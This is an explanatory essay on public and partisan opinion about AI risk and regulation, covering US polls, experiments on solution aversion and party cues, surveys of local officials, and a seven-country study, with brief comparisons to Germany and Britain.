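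At the other extreme, the AP-NORC question about human control does not mention a law, a cost or a politician, and almost nobody favors letting AI get out of control. People who want licensing could support human control, and so could people who think private companies will keep AI under control if the government buys from the right ones.

Democrats and Republicans disagree more about specific tradeoffs. In the Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. That division matters to safety advocates who want an international agreement. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely to put a high priority on competing with countries such as China, while Democrats were more likely to put a high priority on limiting environmental harm.

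Republican voters do not always agree with Republican leaders in Washington. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, asked about preemption of state AI laws in three surveys between June and November 2025 and reported "overwhelming bipartisan opposition". Trump signed his order against those laws in December. The institute's results are weaker evidence than Pew's or AP-NORC's because it had taken a side in the debate, and the polls on California's SB 1047 showed how easily a question worded to favor one side can produce a large majority.

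### Republicans and military AI

People can want more regulation without wanting the state to have more power. Quinnipiac asked about military uses of AI in March 2026, about three weeks after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. It found that 56% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats supported using AI to select military targets, while 61% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats supported using it for surveillance "for security purposes".

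These gaps are larger than any in the table, and they conflict with the usual view of Republicans as the party of small government. Democrats were more willing to let the state restrict AI, and Republicans were more willing to let the state use it. The questions did not specify surveillance of Americans or weapons that act without human approval, which were the issues that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. Some Republicans may support AI that picks targets for an officer to check but oppose a fully autonomous weapon.

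### Is danger bipartisan and policy partisan?

The polls only partly support the common summary that Americans of both parties agree AI is dangerous but disagree about what to do. Landymore draws roughly this conclusion from Politico's poll, writing that most Americans accept the threat but are "split on how to tackle it".

Most Trump voters see at least a moderate risk to humanity, and most Republicans want more regulation. If a majority in each party counts as agreement, then the parties agree about that policy as well as about the danger. The gaps between the parties are also similar for danger and policy. In the table's 2026 polls, they range from 10 to 24 points on danger and from close to zero to 24 on policy.

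Politico's poll allows the fairest comparison, because the same people answered both questions on the same days. The gap was 10 points on danger and 14 on a pause. Sampling error could easily produce a difference of that size. The margin of error of a partisan gap is roughly

1.96 × √(p_D(1 − p_D)/n_D + p_R(1 − p_R)/n_R)

where p_D and p_R are the shares of Democrats and Republicans giving the answer, and n_D and n_R are the numbers interviewed. Annenberg interviewed 646 Democrats and 519 Republicans, according to its *AI Topline* (2026). For its gap of 24 points, the margin comes to about 5.4 points in either direction, and the weighting that pollsters use to make samples representative usually increases it. Gaps that differ by only 4 points are therefore practically the same. For the same reason, the 6-point gap in the smaller Fox News poll may not be a real difference.

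Trump voters were almost evenly split on a pause, with 44% in favor and 40% wanting to keep building more advanced AI. Harris voters favored a pause by 58% to 28%. Part of this difference may come from their different views of the danger. If only people who see at least a moderate risk want a pause, then 44 out of every 60 worried Trump voters want one (73%), compared with 58 out of every 70 worried Harris voters (83%). If 70% of Trump voters were worried, and 73% of those still wanted a pause, support among Trump voters would rise to about 51%. That would close about half of the 14-point gap. The other half would come from something else, such as distrust of regulation or fear of China. The assumption is too simple, since people may also want a pause to protect jobs, but the calculation shows that disagreement about the danger and disagreement about how to respond to it can contribute about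 equally to the gap.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans is by far the largest when pollsters name politicians. Annenberg asked whether Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, and 73% of Democrats said she would, compared with 8% of Republicans. That 65-point gap was still the smallest of the eight issues Annenberg tested. The gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

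The partisan gap over AI's danger could also still be growing. In May 2026, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too fast. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. Between the two polls, Trump publicly rejected the AI companies' call to slow down, and Republicans may have followed him. But different pollsters reach different people, so YouGov would have to repeat its question to show that Republicans had changed their minds.

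### Believing in extinction without making it a priority

Many voters who expect AI to cause a catastrophe do not treat it as an important political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely and did not put AI in their top two.

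These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected AI to cause human extinction and ranked it among their top two issues, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among the other 73% of voters, roughly 5% ranked AI in their top two, or about 4% of all voters. Those who expected extinction were hardly more likely to prioritize AI, and rounding could account for the whole difference.

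Voters can care about extinction from AI and still vote on other issues. The poll question gave no date, and someone who expects extinction in 200 years may sensibly vote on the price of food. Others may feel that voting can't change the outcome. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he had no way to control where AI was going, though he worried about losing his job to it. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

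The low priority may also mean that people do not hold the belief very firmly. Someone who has thought little about extinction may call it likely in one survey and unlikely in the next, or adopt whatever their party's leaders say. This would help explain how Democrats and Republicans could switch positions on the danger within about three years, even though they had little direct evidence about superintelligence in either period.

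AI became a higher priority after that poll. Navigator asks people to choose five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. It still came far behind the cost of living, which 61% chose. The rise was fastest around the September warnings, but Navigator's figures do not show whether the new interest came from fear of extinction, cyberattacks, electricity bills or unemployment.

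## Whether perceived danger, ideology or party loyalty drives support for regulation

By 2026 most voters in both parties saw some danger in AI and most wanted more regulation, but polls can't show whether seeing danger causes people to support regulation. At least four explanations are possible.

The simplest explanation for support for regulation is that people who think AI is dangerous want the government to control it. If so, new evidence of danger should increase support among voters of every kind.

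People may also apply their general view of government to AI. If so, their opinions on taxes and welfare should predict their opinions on AI regulation, and two people who are equally afraid of AI could still disagree about regulating it.

Voters may instead follow their party's leaders. If so, their opinions should shift when the leaders change position, even if AI and the voters' principles stay the same.

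The last explanation, solution aversion, reverses the usual order. People doubt that a danger exists because they dislike the proposed remedy. Someone who expects a law to be costly or open to abuse would lower their estimate of p, the decision rule's probability of catastrophe without the law, even though neither objection affects that probability. If this explanation is right, changing the proposed remedy should change how dangerous people think AI is.

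### Doubting a problem because of its solution

The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay coined the term "solution aversion" in 2014 and tested the idea on climate change. Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some also read about a remedy based on government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, and others read about a free-market one, such as innovative green technology. Campbell and Kay then asked participants whether they believed the forecast.

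Only 22% of Republicans believed it when the proposed remedy was regulation, compared with 55% when the remedy was the free market. Democrats' answers did not depend on the remedy. Liberals showed a similar effect in another experiment, where people who favored gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws.

The experiments were small, with fewer than 200 participants each. If 25 Republicans had read each version, the margin of error on the 33-point difference would be about 25 points either way, so the true effect could be much smaller. Another, more innocent explanation is that Republicans were judging the source. A Republican who reads a call for carbon taxes may conclude that a left-wing activist wrote the text and trust its forecast less.

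A larger experiment by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and his colleagues (2015) supports the same conclusion. About 3,000 people in the United States and England read a news article and then judged a study of climate change. Opposing cultural groups disagreed less about the study after reading an article that discussed geoengineering (cooling the planet with technology) than after reading one that called for stricter limits on pollution.

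### Cultural cognition

According to Kahan's broader theory, cultural cognition, people judge risks in ways that fit the values of the groups they belong to. He places people on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. On this theory, individualists tend to dismiss environmental dangers because accepting them would justify restrictions on business.

In a 2011 experiment with about 1,500 Americans, Kahan and colleagues invented scientists with impressive credentials and varied their opinions. When a scientist said that climate change was real and caused by people, 88% of egalitarian communitarians but only 23% of hierarchical individualists called him a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. If people treat AI researchers the same way, Geoffrey Hinton's warnings will mostly persuade those whose values already incline them to accept regulation.

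The psychologist Sander van der Linden argued in 2016 that the theory risks circularity, because the questions that measure people's values are partly about the political disputes that the values are meant to explain. Kahan had reported that people who were good with numbers were the most biased when they interpreted data on gun control, but in 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no such pattern in a large American sample. James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued more generally in 2019 that two people who both want the truth can draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they trust different sources, and that most experiments can't distinguish this from wishful thinking.

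The theory also fits the early politics of AI poorly. Under the theory, individualists should have worried least about a new technology that might invite regulation, but Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2023.

### Following party leaders

Loyalty to a party is hard to separate from agreement with its principles, because leaders usually say what their party already believes. The political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope got around this problem by studying responses to Donald Trump, who had at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. In an experiment published in 2019, they told some people that Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Republicans, especially strong partisans and those who knew little about politics, moved towards whichever position they were told was his.

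Party leaders should be able to influence voters' views on AI easily because few voters have firm opinions about it. Trump's embrace of the industry could explain why Republicans became less worried than Democrats. But Republicans might also have grown less worried because they disliked the regulation that Democrats and AI companies kept proposing, which would be solution aversion. The timing of these events doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

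### What local officials thought

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and another 504 in 2023, about six months after it.

Republicans gave less support to the statement that the government should regulate AI (β = −0.363). The coefficient describes one step on a scale that runs from Democrat (0) through independent (1) to Republican (2), so the full difference between the parties is twice as large. Doubling the coefficients gives these gaps on an answer scale from −2 to 2:

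| Question | Republicans compared with Democrats | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| *AI's effects from 2025 to 2050* | | |
| Surveillance will increase | +0.06 | No |
| Misinformation will increase | +0.09 | No |
| Inequality will increase | −0.09 | No |
| A war between great powers will become more likely | −0.02 | No |
| *Policy* | | |
| The government should regulate AI | −0.73 | Yes |
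| Rules should ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair | −0.61 | Yes |
| Data privacy rules should be stricter | −0.37 | No |
| Corporate income taxes should be higher | −1.32 | Yes |
| The government should provide a universal basic income | −1.72 | Yes |

The parties did not differ significantly on any of the seven harms in the survey, which also included political polarization, discrimination and international conflict. Where they did differ on AI's effects, Republicans were more pessimistic, expecting somewhat worse results for physical health and quality of life.

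Fear of these harms therefore can't explain why Republican officials wanted less regulation. Solution aversion doesn't explain the results well either, since it predicts that people who dislike regulation will play down the harms. Officials' general views of government explain the results much better. The gap between the parties was widest on taxes and basic income, which they had argued about long before ChatGPT, and narrower on rules written specifically for AI.

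Party loyalty is harder to rule out. Hatz and colleagues counted independents who called themselves conservative as Republicans, so their measure mixes party with ideology. But in the spring of 2023, national Republicans had no settled position on AI regulation for local officials to follow. Lindsey Graham wanted a new agency, while Josh Hawley preferred lawsuits.

The survey also did not ask about extinction or loss of control, so the parties may have disagreed about those. The researchers counted "don't know" answers, which were common, as neutral. When they estimated those answers statistically instead, 21 more of the differences in their models became significant, though not all of these were differences between the parties.

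Between the two surveys, support for regulation rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democratic officials. It is unlikely that so many Republicans changed their philosophy of government in a year, which makes fear a more plausible explanation than ideology. The share of officials who thought AI's overall effect by 2100 would be negative rose from 35% to 55%, although expectations for the period up to 2050 did not change significantly. Different officials took part each year, so the researchers could not check whether those who became more pessimistic also came to support regulation.

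### Choosing between proposals in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found that ideology mattered much less among the general public. Its survey experiment, run in December 2025, included 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal called for national or international rules, written by either governments or technology firms, that aimed either to protect people's safety or to strengthen innovation. A computer combined these features at random, so if people chose safety proposals more often, it was because they preferred safety, not because those proposals tended to have another feature they liked.

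Respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. That gap was roughly four times as large as the preference for governments over firms or for international over national rules. The gap was wider among people who thought AI was risky, while left-wing and right-wing respondents made similar choices.

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether AI required regulation at all. After adjusting for other characteristics, people who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.634 points higher than those who saw it as a low risk. Compared with centrists, left-wingers scored 0.088 points higher and right-wingers 0.044 lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Trust in government made no significant difference either. Education was also a strong predictor, with highly educated people scoring 0.661 points higher than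 those with a low level of education, and income had a similar effect.

To measure ideology, the researchers asked about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibility for people's welfare. These questions come close to measuring the general attitude to state power that is supposed to explain opposition to AI regulation, so the weak result is evidence against that explanation. But "left" and "right" may mean different things in China and the United States, and averaging across seven countries could hide an American effect. The choice task also had no option to reject regulation, so a libertarian who disliked both proposals in a pair still had to pick one.

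### Fear, trust and bans

An American survey of 1,099 adults from May to July 2023 also gives strong evidence that fear drives support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the survey, which measured perceived risk with four statements, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The survey also measured support for slowing AI development and for banning certain kinds of AI, such as AI smarter than humans.

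An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) in perceived risk went with an increase of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing AI and 0.59 in support for bans. For trust in government, the figures were 0.16 and 0.12. Demographics, political orientation and exposure to AI together explained 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI. Adding trust in government, companies and AI raised this to 28%, and then adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

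People who trusted governments more were less likely to want AI slowed down (a correlation of −0.28). They also tended to trust AI companies and AI itself, which reduces the desire for restrictions. When Bullock and colleagues compared people with similar levels of trust in companies and AI, those who trusted government more were more likely to support regulation. A poll that reported only the first correlation would misleadingly suggest that trust in government makes people oppose AI rules.

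Conservatives were as willing as liberals to slow AI down, and slightly more willing to ban advanced AI. A general dislike of government would have made them less willing to support a ban, since it uses far more state power than an ordinary safety rule. The difference in support for a ban was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for perceived risk, which suggests that conservatives favored bans more because they saw AI as riskier.

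### Blaming one party for AI deception

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) reports experiments that come closer to testing cause and effect. In June 2024 the researchers randomly assigned Americans to groups, one of which read a short text about campaigns that used AI to make fake videos of their opponents. In that group, 38% wanted to stop the development and use of powerful AI immediately, compared with 29% in a group that read nothing. Each group had almost 500 people, so the margin of error on the 9-point difference is about 6 points. Because the groups were random, reading about the harm probably caused the increase.

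Fake campaign videos are an ordinary harm, H in the decision rule, but some people who read about them came to support a halt to powerful AI in general, including systems that have nothing to do with elections.

A second, preregistered experiment with 4,451 people tested party loyalty. Democrats, Republicans and independents either read that Democratic candidates had used AI deceptively, read that Republican candidates had, or read nothing. Democrats' support for a halt rose significantly whichever party had used AI deceptively. If their support depended on loyalty, it should have risen mainly when Republicans were to blame. Reading about the deception did not make people like the party responsible any less, so they blamed the technology more readily than the politicians.

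Among participants who read nothing, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported an immediate halt. Jungherr and colleagues did not try to recruit a representative sample, but the higher Republican support is consistent with conservative support for bans a year earlier. By September 2026, Trump voters were less likely than Harris voters to want a pause. Party leadership is a plausible explanation for the change, since Trump had returned to office and promoted the industry, while conservative principles had not reversed in two years.

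The experiment varied which party had misused AI, so it did not test whether people support a policy because their party's leaders endorse it. A Democrat can be angry about fake videos from either party and still take their opinion of a licensing law from Democratic leaders.

### Why officials and the public may differ

Party strongly predicted local officials' views on regulation, but ideology hardly predicted the public's. This may be partly because politicians think about politics more systematically than the public does. An official who has spent years voting on taxes and business permits already has a principle to apply to AI, whereas most voters have never needed one. Officials also depend on their party's activists and donors, who may punish them for taking unusual positions.

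Education and income may matter too. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people with a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The better-off group cared less about safety relative to innovation, by 8.5 percentage points, and more strongly preferred governments over firms, by 8.6 points. Local politicians are also well educated, and a third of those in the American survey had a graduate degree. But these differences concern the kind of regulation people prefer, and they don't explain why Republican and Democratic officials disagree.

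The contrast may also come from differences between the studies. One measured party in the United States in 2022 and 2023, and the other measured economic ideology in seven countries in 2025. A proper comparison would require asking officials and voters the same questions in the same month.

### Which belief came first

The link between fear and support for regulation is the most consistent result in these studies, but the correlation does not show what causes it. Fear may make people want rules, people who dislike rules may convince themselves there is less to fear, or something else, such as distrust of technology companies, may produce both fear and support for rules. In the 2023 survey, people who trusted AI companies less also saw more danger and were keener to slow AI down, which would be expected under any of the three explanations.

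Statistical adjustment doesn't show whether perceived risk shapes policy preferences or the reverse. When Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk to their model, they assumed that it comes before policy preferences. They would also have found a strong relationship if they had predicted perceived risk from policy preferences. They acknowledge that their data cannot establish causes.

The fake-video experiment shows that learning about a harm can increase support for strict rules, but it doesn't rule out the reverse, that people's views of the rules affect how serious they think the harm is. The seven-country experiment varied the proposed rules but measured perceived AI risk before people saw them, so it could not detect solution aversion. None of these AI studies varied the politician who endorsed a remedy. An experiment could test for both effects by giving everyone the same warning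 about AI, then randomly offering either a federal licensing agency or privately funded safety research, endorsed by either Trump or a leading Democrat. Participants would then say how dangerous they think AI is and whether they support the remedy. If Republicans thought AI was more dangerous when the remedy was private research, that would be solution aversion. If only their support for the remedy changed, their general view of government would better explain it. If their answers changed with the politician, they would be following their leaders.

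Such a study would need only about 770 Republicans to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two remedies. The 2024 party experiment had 1,485.

### Germany and Britain

In Germany, as in the United States, politics predicts views on regulation better than it predicts views on danger, though the German pattern is weaker. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed a government survey of 1,506 people from June 2023. In its model, 94% of left-wing voters and 88% of right-wing voters supported legal requirements for AI. Voting intention explained 13.4% of the variation in that support and 0.0% of the variation in fear that AI would become uncontrollable. That fear explained only 0.4% of the variation in support, perhaps because 90% of Germans wanted legal requirements, which left little disagreement to explain.

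The evidence from Britain concerns leaders rather than voters. In autumn 2023 the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that in the most extreme case humanity might lose control of AI completely. That November he hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and he set up a state institute to test advanced models. Yet he said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and his government proposed no new law for frontier AI. Sunak took existential risk more seriously than most American politicians of either party at the time, but this did not lead him to support binding rules.

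Labour, Britain's main party of the left, promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. This resembled the American division, in which the left is readier to legislate. After winning the election that July, Labour delayed the bill and put more emphasis on economic growth. Public opinion does not obviously explain the delay, since the preference for safety over innovation in the seven-country experiment was strongest in Britain and Germany.
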